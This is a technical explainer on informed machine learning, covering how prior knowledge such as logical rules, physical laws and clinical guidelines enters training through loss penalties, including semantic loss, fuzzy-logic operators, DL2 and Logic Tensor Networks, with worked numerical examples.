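# Informed machine learning: adding prior domain knowledge to training through loss penalties

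## What does a knowledge penalty add to ordinary training?

Informed machine learning methods train a predictive model on both a dataset and prior knowledge, such as a physical law, a logical rule, a clinical guideline or an expert's idea of a plausible range. A common way to combine the two is to add a knowledge penalty to the loss that training minimises. The penalty grows as the model's outputs depart from the knowledge. Researchers mostly use knowledge penalties when labelled data are scarce, or when a prediction that breaks a known law would be useless however well the model fits the data on average.

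### Ordinary training

Most work in the field starts from supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Each example pairs an input x (say, a patient's age, weight and blood pressure) with a label y, the correct output (whether the patient developed a disease). The model is a function f with adjustable numbers called parameters. In a neural network, which stacks many layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps, the parameters are mostly the weights in those sums. Training adjusts the parameters to bring f(x) close to y.

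A loss function measures how far a model's prediction is from the label. For a numerical prediction, the loss is often the squared difference, so predicting 7 when the label is 5 gives a loss of 4. For a predicted probability, it is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. Hu and Xing (2023), in *Toward a 'Standard Model' of Machine Learning*, describe minimising this second loss as perhaps the most common way to estimate a model's parameters.

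Gradient descent does the minimising. The gradient ∇L lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss L would rise if that parameter went up slightly. The algorithm moves every parameter a small step the other way, recomputes the gradient and repeats, often many thousands of times:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

θ stands for all the parameters, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In neural networks, an algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient, usually on a small batch of examples at a time. This works only if the loss has a slope. A rule that a prediction either passes or fails has no slope, so a written rule needs translating into one with a slope before it can enter a loss.

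A low loss on the training examples does not guarantee good predictions on other data, because a model with many parameters can overfit, meaning it fits accidents of the examples it was trained on. For example, in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, Stewart and Ermon (2016) trained a network to report the horizontal position of a walking person in video, using labels from only 11 short trajectories. The network's outputs had a 99.8% correlation with the true positions on the training frames, but only 80.5% on test frames.

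The usual remedy is regularisation, which means any addition to training that favours some models over others for reasons other than fit to the labels. One standard form adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss, so that training keeps large weights only if they improve the fit enough to offset the penalty. Penalties like this favour simple functions in general and contain no facts about how people walk. Stewart and Ermon also trained the same network without labels, on the assumption that a person walks at constant speed over short stretches, and got a correlation of 95.4%. They fitted the scale and origin of the outputs separately for each trajectory before measuring the correlation, so the network had not fully learned to locate a person. Still, the assumption supplied information that the labels from 11 trajectories had not.

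### The three-part objective

The field takes its name from *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019), a survey that classifies the ways of building knowledge into models. Under its definition, the knowledge exists beforehand, comes from a source separate from the data, and enters the learning process explicitly. An expert who labels images or picks input features does not meet this definition, because that knowledge is used only to make the dataset and so is not a second source. A model trained only on simulator output does not qualify either, but one trained on both simulations and real measurements does. Von Rueden and colleagues do not treat the boundary as strict, since every learning method rests on some assumptions about the problem. They want to make those assumptions explicit.

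For knowledge that enters through the loss, they write the objective as follows:

f* = arg min over f of [ λₗ Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λᵣ R(f) + λₖ Lₖ(f(xᵢ), xᵢ) ]

"Arg min over f" means the function f that makes the bracket smallest, and f* is that function, the trained model. The index i runs over the examples. L is the label loss, and its sum over the examples is the data term. R is an ordinary regulariser, such as the penalty on squared weights. Lₖ, the knowledge term, measures how far the model's outputs violate the prior knowledge, in practice summed or averaged over many inputs. The three λs set how much each part counts. Multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change f*, so only their ratios matter, and we can fix λₗ at 1 and write λ for λₖ, the knowledge weight. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary regularised training. As λ grows, the data term matters less, and choosing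 a value in between is a separate problem.

Papers differ in which term λ multiplies. *Informed Machine Learning with Knowledge Landmarks* (Dai, Pedrycz and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the data term by λ and the knowledge term by 1 − λ, so a larger λ gives the knowledge less influence.

Von Rueden and colleagues illustrate the knowledge term with an example from lake modelling. Water lower in a lake is at least as dense as the water above it. Suppose a model predicts a density of 999.8 kilograms per cubic metre at a depth of two metres and 999.5 at five metres. A simple penalty is the upper density minus the lower one, or zero if that difference is negative. Here the penalty is 0.3, and computing it requires no density measurements at either depth. Gradient descent on this penalty lowers the first prediction and raises the second until the order is right, after which the penalty is zero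 and has no further effect.

The first difference between the knowledge term and the regulariser beside it is what each acts on. A weight penalty depends only on the parameters, so its value is the same whatever inputs the model receives. The knowledge term depends on the model's outputs and affects the parameters only through them. Two networks with different weights but identical predictions therefore receive the same knowledge penalty, while shrinking a network's weights need not put its predicted lake densities in the correct order. *A review of some techniques for inclusion of domain-knowledge* (Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction, calling penalties on a model's complexity syntactic and penalties on its predictions semantic. An example of a semantic penalty is one that requires an output to lie between 3 and 6.

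The other difference is that yᵢ does not appear in Lₖ, so the knowledge term needs only an input and the model's output. Stewart and Ermon dropped the data term entirely. They filmed 65 throws of an object with a laptop webcam, which gave 602 frames, and trained a network to predict the object's height in each frame. For every five consecutive frames, they fitted a parabola to the network's predictions, with its curvature set by gravity, and penalised the gaps between the predictions and the parabola. The predicted heights had a 90.1% correlation with manual measurements, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on labels and an expected 12.1% for random output.

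In the walking experiment, the knowledge penalty was not enough on its own. A network that gives the same position for every frame also describes a person moving at a constant speed of zero, and Stewart and Ermon found that training always ended there unless they prevented it. They had to add a reward for varied outputs and a penalty for outputs outside a fixed range. A model can therefore have zero violation and still be wrong, because many models may respect the knowledge, and the labels normally determine which of them training produces.

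More often, researchers keep the labels they have and evaluate the knowledge term on extra, unlabelled inputs. *Neural Networks Enhancement with Logical Knowledge* (2020) points out that a penalty covers only the predictions made in training, so a model that satisfies every rule there may still break one on a new input. Unlabelled inputs address this weakness by letting training check the rules over a wider area. Dai and colleagues use this approach where accurate measurements cover only a small part of a system's operating range. Their data term applies only within that part, while their knowledge term covers the whole range with coarse statements about which regions of inputs go with which regions of outputs. On two physics benchmarks, the combined model predicted the full range more accurately than one trained on the local data alone.

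### What a measure of violation must satisfy

Not every function of the outputs will do as a penalty. Karanam, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Human-Allied Learning of Probabilistic Circuits*, set out the requirements formally. Probabilistic circuits are models that represent a probability distribution as a network of sums and products, but nothing in the requirements depends on that. A penalty function assigns each model a number, zero or greater, such that:

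1. the number is zero exactly when the model does not violate the knowledge;
2. one model gets a smaller number than another exactly when it violates the knowledge to a lesser extent;
3. for two pieces of knowledge, the total violation is the sum of the two penalties.

For gradient descent, the function must also be differentiable, at least almost everywhere. Karanam and colleagues use two basic forms. If two quantities should be equal, the penalty is the absolute difference between them, summed over the relevant pairs of data points. If a quantity f should exceed another quantity g, the penalty is the square of g − f + ε wherever that sum is positive, and zero elsewhere. The small margin ε in effect strengthens the constraint, requiring f to exceed g by at least ε. Strictly, this violates the first requirement, because a model in which f exceeds g by less than ε is consistent with the original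 knowledge but is still penalized.

The second requirement depends on how somebody defines "a lesser extent". Suppose one model breaks a rule once, by two units, and another breaks it twice, by one unit each time. If the penalty sums the absolute differences, both models score 2. If it sums their squares, the first scores 4 and the second scores 2. The domain knowledge rarely determines which model is worse, so the person who writes the penalty decides, often without saying so.

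An earlier paper, *A Method for Learning from Hints* (Abu-Mostafa, 1992), required only that the penalty be zero for a model that matches the true function, so that enforcing the knowledge can never exclude that function. When the knowledge is true, a penalty that meets the first requirement of Karanam and colleagues also meets this one. The two requirements conflict when the knowledge is false, because a penalty that accurately measures departure from a false rule is positive for the correct model.

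### Other places for knowledge

Von Rueden and colleagues distinguish four places where knowledge can enter: the training data, the set of functions that the model's design allows, the learning algorithm, and the finished model. An engineer can add simulated examples to the data or compute new input features from a known formula. The architecture can also encode a fact, as convolutional networks do by treating a visual pattern alike wherever it lies in an image. After training, a check can discard outputs that contradict what people know. A loss penalty belongs to the learning algorithm and leaves the architecture unchanged. It is a soft constraint, meaning that a violation raises the loss during training but remains possible afterwards. Dash and colleagues warn that this may not suit safety-critical uses, which can need a rule to hold every time. They describe a hard constraint, which transforms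 the output layer so that no violation can occur. *Knowledge Integration in Differentiable Models* (2026) compares soft and hard versions on a model of an electrical generator. The hard version places the exact governing equations inside the model as a solver, so that every candidate obeys them by construction. Abu-Mostafa wrote in 1992 that building a property in directly gives its full benefit, and that he intended his own method for cases where this is impossible.

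### From hints to informed machine learning

Abu-Mostafa's method closely resembles the modern one. He defined a hint as any property that the function to be learned was known to have, such as symmetry, always increasing with some input, or staying within a certain range. Each hint had an error measure, estimated by averaging over sampled inputs, and training minimised a weighted sum of these errors, with the labelled examples treated as another hint. He also noticed that the algorithm could give a hint more weight by processing more examples of it, instead of multiplying its error. *Hints* (1995), a review, illustrated the approach on foreign-exchange forecasting. Abu-Mostafa and a co-author also tried hints that the output always increases with certain inputs on credit card applications and medical diagnosis.

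*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN, a system that translates a set of logical rules into a neural network and then refines the network on data by backpropagation. The rules determine the network's starting point, but no term in the loss penalizes the network for departing from them during training.

Fung, Mangasarian and Shavlik (2002), in *Knowledge-Based Support Vector Machine Classifiers*, put knowledge back into the objective. A support vector machine separates two classes with a plane, placed as far as possible from the examples of each. Fung and colleagues added whole regions of the input space that an expert had assigned to one class. The sum they minimised had the same three parts as the later objective: a weighted penalty for errors in the data, a separately weighted penalty for violations of the regions, and a term for the size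 of the plane's coefficients.

One test used doctors' rules for whether breast cancer would return within 60 months. The rules predicted recurrence for patients with at least five affected lymph nodes and a tumour of at least four centimetres, and no recurrence for those with no affected nodes and a tumour of at most 1.9 centimetres. Applied directly, they covered only 32 of 110 patients and were right for 22, or 20% of the whole group. A classifier trained on the rules alone, with zero weight on the patient data, classified every patient with 66.4% accuracy, about the same as the 66.2% of a standard support vector machine trained on the data. Neither figure is high, and adding the data to the rules did not noticeably improve accuracy. But in a second test, on recognising a type of DNA sequence, a classifier trained on both data and rules made 5 errors in 106 cases, compared with 9 for the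 same kind of classifier without the rules.

Diligenti, Gori and colleagues (2010), in *Multitask Kernel-based Learning with Logic Constraints*, extended the penalty to logical statements that link several classifiers, such as "everything in class A is also in class B". Their cost function has a fitting term computed on labelled examples, a regulariser, and a constraint term computed on both labelled and unlabelled examples. The constraint term could create local minima, where gradient descent stops although a better solution exists elsewhere, so they trained on the labels first and added the constraints only after that training had converged. Diligenti, Gori and Saccà (2017), in *Semantic-based regularization for learning and inference*, gave the approach its settled form and enforced the constraints on the test inputs as well.

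By then, physicists and engineers were adding equations to the loss under various names, including physics-guided and physics-informed neural networks. Von Rueden and colleagues complained that so many names made the field hard to follow, and proposed the term "informed machine learning" to cover all of it.

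## How is a written rule turned into a number that training can reduce?

Suppose a model predicts diabetes, and a doctor supplies the rule that a patient with a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30 and a glucose level of at least 126 milligrams per decilitre has diabetes. The rule's condition depends only on the inputs, so training cannot change whether a patient meets it. The conclusion depends on p, the probability the model gives to diabetes.

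If a patient does not meet the condition, the rule holds whatever the model predicts, and the penalty is zero. If the patient does meet it, the rule holds exactly when the patient has diabetes, to which the model assigns probability p. The usual penalty is −log p, which is also the loss for a training example labeled "diabetes". *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) includes an axiom that the penalty for a rule that fixes one output should be proportional to the loss for the corresponding label.

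So the rule acts as a pseudo-label with weight λ. For an unlabelled patient who meets the condition, the loss is −λ log p. For a patient already labelled as diabetic, the rule makes that label count 1 + λ times. If the label is "no diabetes", the two terms conflict, and the loss is −log(1 − p) − λ log p. This patient's loss is minimized at p = λ/(1 + λ), which is one third when λ = 0.5. Adding a copy of each matching patient to the dataset, with the label "diabetes" and the weight λ, would give the same training signal without any logic.

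The exact match with a label depends on using the logarithm. The slope of −log p is −1/p, so it gets steeper as the prediction gets worse. Onoue and Kojima (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Discrete Black-Box Optimization Using Tensor Decomposition*, used a different penalty for a rule of the same kind. In their search for good engineering designs, the predicted cost of an infeasible design must be at least some threshold τ. Their penalty is max(0, τ − prediction), which has the same slope for small and large violations.

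### When the model predicts both sides of the rule

Now suppose the model predicts both parts of the rule "A implies B", where A is "the object in the image is a raven" and B is "the object is black". It gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.3. The rule no longer supplies a pseudo-label, because the inputs do not establish whether the object is a raven.

One option is fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The probabilities of A and B, here a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, serve as their truth values. In Łukasiewicz logic, a common version of fuzzy logic, the truth value of "A implies B" is min(1, 1 − a + b) = 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5. The loss is one minus the truth value, which is also 0.5. Another version uses products and gives the implication a truth value of 1 − a + ab = 1 − 0.8 + 0.24 = 0.44. The loss is then the negative logarithm of the truth value,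 which is 0.82.

Xu and colleagues proposed semantic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the rule holds when we sample each output independently. Only a raven that isn't black breaks the rule, and the probability of sampling one is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.44, and the loss is again 0.82. The product formula gives the same result because 1 − a + ab equals 1 − a(1 − b), the probability that the rule holds. For longer rules, the product formula and semantic loss usually give different results.

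For the loss −log(1 − a + ab), the slopes are:

∂L/∂a = (1 − b)/(1 − a + ab) = 0.7/0.44 = 1.59

∂L/∂b = −a/(1 − a + ab) = −0.8/0.44 = −1.82

The table adds the Gödel implication, whose truth value is 1 if a ≤ b and otherwise b.

| Scheme | Truth or probability | Loss | Slope for a | Slope for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | −1 |
| Product | 0.44 | 0.82 | 1.59 | −1.82 |
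| Semantic loss | 0.44 | 0.82 | 1.59 | −1.82 |
| Gödel | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | −1 |

Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it lowers a and raises b at the same time with every scheme here except Gödel's. If we could adjust the probabilities directly, a step of size 0.1 on the semantic loss would lower a from 0.8 to 0.64 and raise b from 0.3 to 0.48, and the probability that the rule holds would rise from 0.44 to 0.67. In a network, the step changes shared parameters instead, so the actual changes in a and b also depend on those parameters.

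The loss falls to zero if a reaches 0 or if b reaches 1. A model can thus satisfy "ravens are black" by no longer recognising ravens. With semantic loss, b gets the stronger push when a + b is more than 1, and a gets it when the sum is less. In effect the more confident prediction moves less, which helps only if the confident prediction is the correct one. (When wrong meanings for the outputs satisfy both the rules and the labels, the result can be a reasoning shortcut.)

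van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, list four ways to treat a model's report of a non-black raven. The object may be a black raven, it may be something else that isn't black, both predictions may be wrong, or it may be a real exception. They argue that "something else that isn't black" is most likely, simply because the world contains far more non-black things that aren't ravens than it does ravens. If so, a good penalty should often lower a, which the Gödel implication can never do.

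### Semantic loss in general

For a rule α about n yes-or-no outputs with predicted probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the definition is

semantic loss = −log Σ [ Π pᵢ (outputs that are true in x) × Π (1 − pᵢ) (outputs that are false in x) ]

where the sum runs over every assignment x of true and false to the outputs that satisfies α. Xu and colleagues allow any constant multiple of this, which λ can absorb.

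Take the rule that exactly one of three classes is correct, with predictions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Three assignments satisfy it:

- only the first is true: 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.378
- only the second is true: 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.108
- only the third is true: 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.028

The probabilities of the three ways to get exactly one "true" add up to 0.514, so the semantic loss is 0.67. The loss isn't zero, even though the predictions sum to one, because semantic loss treats them as the probabilities of three independent draws. It reaches zero when one prediction is 1 and the others are 0. Here the slopes of the loss with respect to the three predictions are −0.56, 0.43 and 0.51, so training raises the first prediction and lowers the other two. Unlabelled examples can therefore help train the model to commit to a class, but labels are still needed to teach it which class is right.

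Xu and colleagues proved that their definition is the only one, up to a constant factor, that satisfies a set of axioms. Besides the match with labels, the axioms require that making a rule stricter never reduces its loss, and that the loss is zero when the outputs are all exactly 0 or 1 and the rule requires exactly those values. The loss must also be differentiable, and the loss of a complete assignment must correspond to its probability under independent sampling. The theorem needs this independence axiom to single out the formula, but someone who thinks the outputs depend on each other has little reason to accept it.

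Semantic loss is therefore the same for any two logically equivalent wordings of a rule, because each is at least as strict as the other and so neither can have the smaller loss. Fuzzy logics lack this property. Under product logic, writing the exactly-one rule as "at least one class is true, and no two are true together" gives the predictions above a truth value of 0.559, while joining the three permitted cases with "or" gives 0.461. The actual probability is 0.514. Repeating a rule can also change the product-logic loss. If a knowledge base contains "A implies B" twice, that loss doubles from 0.82 to 1.64 in the raven example, while the semantic loss of the combined rule stays at 0.82.

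Xu and colleagues tried to build a fuzzy version of the exactly-one rule for comparison. One wording had a truth value of 1 for every prediction, and another stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither gave the network anything to learn from. Łukasiewicz logic shows how this can happen. Its "or" adds truth values and caps the total at 1, so "at least one class is true" is fully true for any predictions that sum to 1. "Not both" is also fully true for every pair of classes, because no two of those predictions can add up to more than 1.

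### The cost of an exact probability

The sum inside semantic loss is a weighted model count, which is the total weight of all the assignments that satisfy a formula. Computing it is a standard problem in automated reasoning. With 20 outputs there are 1,048,576 assignments, and each further output doubles the number, so checking them one by one soon becomes impractical.

There is often a shortcut. For the exactly-one rule, we can go through the outputs in order and track the probability that none has been true so far and the probability that exactly one has. After the first output, these are 0.4 and 0.6. After the second, they are 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. After the third, the probability of exactly one is 0.54 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.1 = 0.514, as before. The number of steps grows in proportion to n, whereas the direct formula takes about n² steps.

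Circuit compilation finds such shortcuts automatically by rewriting the rule as a circuit of "and" and "or" gates. The branches of each "and" gate share no outputs, so their probabilities can be multiplied, and the branches of each "or" gate can never be true together, so their probabilities can be added. Doing this at every gate gives the exact probability that the rule holds. One pass up the circuit computes the loss and one pass down computes the gradient, each in time proportional to the circuit's size. The rewriting is necessary because the branches of the original formula usually overlap. Product fuzzy logic skips this step and applies its arithmetic to the formula as written, which is why it gave 0.559 and 0.461 above.

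Compilation happens once, before training, but it can take a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues note that it is efficient for some families of rules and theoretically hard for others. They managed it for rules as complicated as "these edges form a path through a grid of 16 points". An approximation may work as well in practice. *Differentiable Logic Programming for Distant Supervision* (2024) evaluates logical rules with continuous values and puts the result in the loss. Its method was about as accurate as methods with exact symbolic solvers and, with one exception, trained much faster.

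### How fuzzy logics translate a formula

Fuzzy logics avoid the counting problem by computing the truth of a formula from the truth of its parts. The model's outputs supply truth values for the simplest statements. "Not A" is 1 − a. For "A and B" there is a choice of functions called t-norms. A t-norm must give the same result in any order or grouping, must never fall when one of its inputs rises, and must return a when b is 1. The most common are:

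- Gödel: min(a, b)
- Łukasiewicz: max(a + b − 1, 0)
- product: ab

Each t-norm, a numerical version of "and", has a matching "or", because "A or B" means "not (not A and not B)". For the product t-norm, the "or" of truth values a and b is a + b − ab. "For all" is usually treated as a long "and" over the examples. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the formula's truth value back to each of the model's outputs.

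Van Krieken and colleagues illustrate this with an image of two objects and the rule that any part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. The model is 90% confident that the first object is a chair and 95% confident that the second is part of it. It gives the second object a 50% chance of being a cushion and a 10% chance of being an armrest. With product operators, the truth of the rule over all pairs of objects is 0.612. The slope of this value is 0.77 for "cushion", 0.43 for "armrest", −0.43 for "chair" and −0.40 for "part of". Training therefore mostly raises the model's confidence that the second object is a cushion, which a person would probably conclude too.

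Other operators do much worse. The Łukasiewicz "and" is zero, with no gradient, unless its inputs are all close to true. Three inputs of 0.6, for instance, sum to 1.8, below the 2 they need to exceed, so training gets no signal although the formula is clearly unsatisfied. Van Krieken and colleagues proved that with n inputs the gradient is non-zero for only 1/n! of all possible input values, which is about one in 3.6 million for ten inputs.

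The Gödel "and" nearly always has a gradient, but only for its lowest input. In a batch of 256 images, a Gödel "for all" therefore corrects only one, which may well be a real exception, such as a raven covered in red paint. With the product a·b, the slope for a is b, so if both are 0.1, the slope is only 0.1 even though the formula is far from true. Taking the logarithm solves this by turning the product into a sum, in which each input x has the slope 1/x whatever the others are. This works directly only when the outermost operator in the formula is an "and" or a "for all".

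Implications ("if A then B") are also difficult because their gradients can act mainly on one side of the rule. The Gödel implication only raises B. If a is 0.1 and b is 0, it raises B even though the model is fairly sure that neither is true. The product implication mostly lowers A on typical data. For an image with a = 0.05 and b = 0.1, the rule's truth value changes 18 times as fast with a as with b. The Łukasiewicz implication pushes A down and B up equally, and stops once a ≤ b. In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020), van Krieken and colleagues proposed measuring what share of the total gradient goes to each side, and what share moves predictions towards the true labels.

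They also designed an alternative, the sigmoidal implication, which passes the truth value through an S-shaped curve to change where the slope is steep. In their experiments, the largest gains over a model without rules came from unusual mixtures of operators that don't obey the ordinary laws of logic. So the logic that best preserves a formula's meaning may not be the best for training.

### DL2

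DL2, short for "Deep Learning with Differentiable Logic", starts from comparisons between numbers, so it can also express rules about quantities such as temperatures or densities. Semantic loss has no direct way to do this, since it needs outputs that are probabilities of yes-or-no facts. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, define the translation as follows:

- s ≤ t becomes max(s − t, 0)
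- "φ and ψ" becomes the sum of their losses
- "φ or ψ" becomes the product of their losses
- s ≠ t becomes a positive constant if the two are equal, and zero otherwise

Here a loss of zero means "true", and the loss has no upper limit. A sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, and a product is zero if any of them is, so the loss is zero exactly when the rule holds.

One of their rules concerns CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. It requires the total probability of the classes that show people to be either very low or very high, say below 0.05 or above 0.95. A total of 0.3 then gives a loss of (0.3 − 0.05) × (0.95 − 0.3) = 0.1625. The slope there is 0.4, so training lowers the total. At exactly 0.5, the rule is furthest from being satisfied, but the slope is zero because the pushes toward a lower and a higher total cancel.

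Fischer and colleagues compare DL2 with Probabilistic Soft Logic, an earlier system that uses the Łukasiewicz formulas. Suppose two outputs should both equal 1 and both are now 0.2. The Łukasiewicz expression is max(0.2 + 0.2 − 1, 0) = 0, and its gradient is zero, so training has no direction in which to adjust the outputs. DL2's loss is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, with a slope of −1 for each output, so training can raise both.

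Because DL2 has no operation for "not", it moves each negation inwards until it reaches a comparison, then reverses the comparison, so "not (s ≤ t)" becomes t < s. This makes negation exact, which it isn't in fuzzy logic. In *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023) give the example of "not (5 ≤ 3)", which is true but has a fuzzy truth value of only 0.25 under one common translation.

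DL2 also treats "A implies B" as "not A, or B", and the loss depends heavily on how we write the rule as comparisons. In the raven example, "the probability of A is at most the probability of B" gives a loss of 0.5, the same as Łukasiewicz logic. "If A is at least 0.5, then B is at least 0.5" gives (0.8 − 0.5) × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.06. The loss also depends on the units used. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) point out in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* that DL2 penalises 21,000 ≤ 20,000 a thousand times as much as 21 ≤ 20. They avoid this in their fuzzy comparisons by dividing the violation by the size of the numbers.

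### Logic Tensor Networks

Logic Tensor Networks combine fuzzy operators with first-order logic, which has objects, properties and the phrases "for all" and "there exists". An object becomes a list of numbers, such as the details of a loan application. A property becomes a neural network that takes this list and returns a truth value between 0 and 1. One property in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) is "approved". The software then connects these networks with fuzzy operators, following the structure of each formula. *LTNtorch* (2024), an implementation for the programming library PyTorch, lets the user choose between product, Gödel and Łukasiewicz operators. The examples in the main paper, *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), all use a numerically stable variant of the product.

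For "for all", a common choice is a kind of average that gives extra weight to failures. If the formula has truth values u₁ to uₙ on n objects, the result is

1 − [ (1/n) Σ (1 − uᵢ)^p ]^(1/p)

where p is now a setting that controls strictness. Suppose the truth values are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. With p = 1, the result is the ordinary mean, 0.7. With p = 2 it falls to 0.59, and as p grows it approaches the minimum, 0.3. "There exists" uses a similar average that gives extra weight to the highest values. Unlike the Łukasiewicz "and", these averages keep a gradient when many objects fail. A rule with genuine exceptions calls for a low p, since a high one would concentrate training on them.

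The last step combines all the formulas into one satisfaction score between 0 and 1. Upreti and Belle (2026), in *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary*, add λ(1 − satisfaction) to the loss of a network that generates synthetic data. They also show that this penalty can leave the worst violations almost uncorrected. The truth value of "b is greater than a" is typically computed by passing (b − a)/s through an S-shaped curve, where s is a width that the user sets. If b falls short of a by ten widths, the truth value is about 0.00005, and the slope, measured per width, is just as small. Minus the logarithm of the truth value would have a slope close to 1 in size there, but a score that averages truth values doesn't take the logarithm.

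The problem is serious when the difference between two quantities is tiny compared with the quantities themselves. In one of Upreti and Belle's chemistry datasets, a molecule's energy must rise between absolute zero and room temperature, but the rise is about 100,000 times smaller than the energies. For such rules, they dropped the penalty and made the rule a hard constraint by having the network produce the lower value, a, and a positive increment, which are added to get the higher value, b.

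### Direct comparisons

*A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) divides these schemes by origin. Logicians developed the fuzzy logics, whose algebra is well understood, while DL2 and its relatives come from machine learning. Some of the weaknesses above arise because no formula for "and" that uses only the truth values of the parts can have three desirable properties at once: "A and A" equals "A", grouping does not matter, and improving any part improves the whole. If a formula had all three, combining A with "A and B" would give "A and B" again. Since the formula always rises with its second input, "A and B" would then have to equal B. By the same argument it would have to equal A, which is impossible when A and B have different truth values.

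If a rule's "and" is computed as the minimum of its parts, only one part gets a gradient. If it is computed by addition or multiplication, a repeated statement counts twice. Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which began as a way to describe signals over time, has a smooth "and", but the result depends on how the statements are grouped. Ślusarz and colleagues checked six logics against a longer list of properties, and none had all of them. Semantic loss avoids this conflict between properties because it works from whole assignments of true and false, but it takes more computation.

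Experiments have not shown any one method to be clearly best either. In 2023, Flinkow and colleagues trained image classifiers on part of Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and part of CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes), with 10% of the labels deliberately wrong. The rules took the form "if the model gives 'car' a probability of at least 10%, it must rate 'truck' at least as likely as 'dog'". The table gives the percentage of correct predictions and the percentage of cases that satisfied the rules for each dataset.

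| Scheme for "implies" | Fashion-MNIST: correct | Fashion-MNIST: rules | CIFAR-10: correct | CIFAR-10: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 77.6 | 84.3 | 79.1 | 48.7 |
| DL2 | 77.9 | 89.2 | 78.6 | 52.2 |
| Gödel | 63.5 | 91.3 | 77.7 | 81.6 |
| Łukasiewicz | 64.6 | 97.3 | 76.1 | 87.8 |
| Product | 76.8 | 92.6 | 79.1 | 80.5 |
| Product, squared inputs | 76.9 | 95.9 | 78.3 | 90.7 |

All of these schemes improved rule satisfaction, and none improved accuracy by more than a fraction of a point. The product forms balanced the two best. The scheme in the last row squares both truth values, applies the product formula and takes the square root. The large drops in accuracy for Gödel and Łukasiewicz on Fashion-MNIST are consistent with the analysis of one-sided and undiscriminating gradients, but part of the cause may be λ. Flinkow and colleagues tried 15 values of λ for each scheme and kept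 the value with the best combined score, choosing 3 for Gödel, 4 for Łukasiewicz and 0.8 for the product. They warn that a poor choice of λ can make a supposedly bad operator beat a good one.

In a separate test on traffic signs, the rule required the total probability of each group of similar signs to be very low or very high. The model trained without rules satisfied it 50% of the time. Training with DL2 or any of four fuzzy versions of "and" raised this to between 74% and 78%, but lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 4.7 points. DL2 had raised rule satisfaction the least on CIFAR-10 but was slightly ahead here on the two measures combined, so the ranking depends on the shape of the rule.

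In the newest comparison, *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026), Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues used a harder test. They trained classifiers to recognise the visible faces of a die, with the rule that exactly one of each pair of opposite faces can be visible. Then they ran an automated search for small changes to each image that would make the model break the rule. Accuracy was between 82.5% and 85.9% for every logic and 83.8% without one, differences within the variation between repeated runs. The search found no violation for 92% of images with the Łukasiewicz and product logics and 90% with DL2, compared with 42% for STL and 26% without any logic.

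Those figures overstate how well the logics with vanishing gradients do, because the search for violations also follows a gradient and can miss violations where the gradient is zero. The order was different when Flinkow and colleagues used formal verification, which checks every possible small change. Their own new Quantitative Linear Logic was highest at 15%, while DL2 and the fuzzy logics were at 3% to 6%. They describe the experiments as demonstrations on small models and say that they could not isolate which property of a logic made the difference. Neither this comparison nor the one from 2023 included semantic loss, so they do not show whether training with an exact probability produces a better model than training with these approximations, which take less computation.

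## How are equations, trends and published effect sizes turned into penalties?

Equations and published statistics are already numerical, so they take less work to turn into penalties than logical rules do. For an equation, the residual is the amount by which the model's output fails to satisfy the equation at a given point. The usual penalty is the square of the residual, averaged over many points.

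Many drugs leave the blood at a rate proportional to the amount that remains:

dC/dt = −kC

In the equation dC/dt = −kC, C is the concentration, t is the time since the dose, and k is a constant. Moving everything to the left side gives the residual, r = dC/dt + kC. Suppose k is 0.2 per hour, and a network takes the time as input and returns the concentration in milligrams per litre.

| Time | Predicted C | Predicted dC/dt | Residual | Squared |
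|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 6.0 | −0.9 | −0.9 + 1.2 = 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 5 hours | 4.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 + 0.8 = 0 | 0 |

The penalty over these two points is 0.045. At two hours, the predicted concentration should fall by 1.2 per hour but falls by only 0.9. The derivative of r² is 2r = 0.6 with respect to dC/dt and 2rk = 0.12 with respect to C, so training mostly makes the curve steeper and lowers it slightly. The software computes dC/dt by differentiating the network with respect to its input, using the same technique that gives the gradient for the parameters.

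The penalty is zero for any curve of the form C = A·e^(−0.2t), including A = 0, which describes a patient who never took the drug, so the labels have to determine A. A single accurate measurement of 10 at time zero is enough to set A = 10, which gives concentrations of 6.7 at two hours and 3.7 at five hours.

### Physics-informed neural networks

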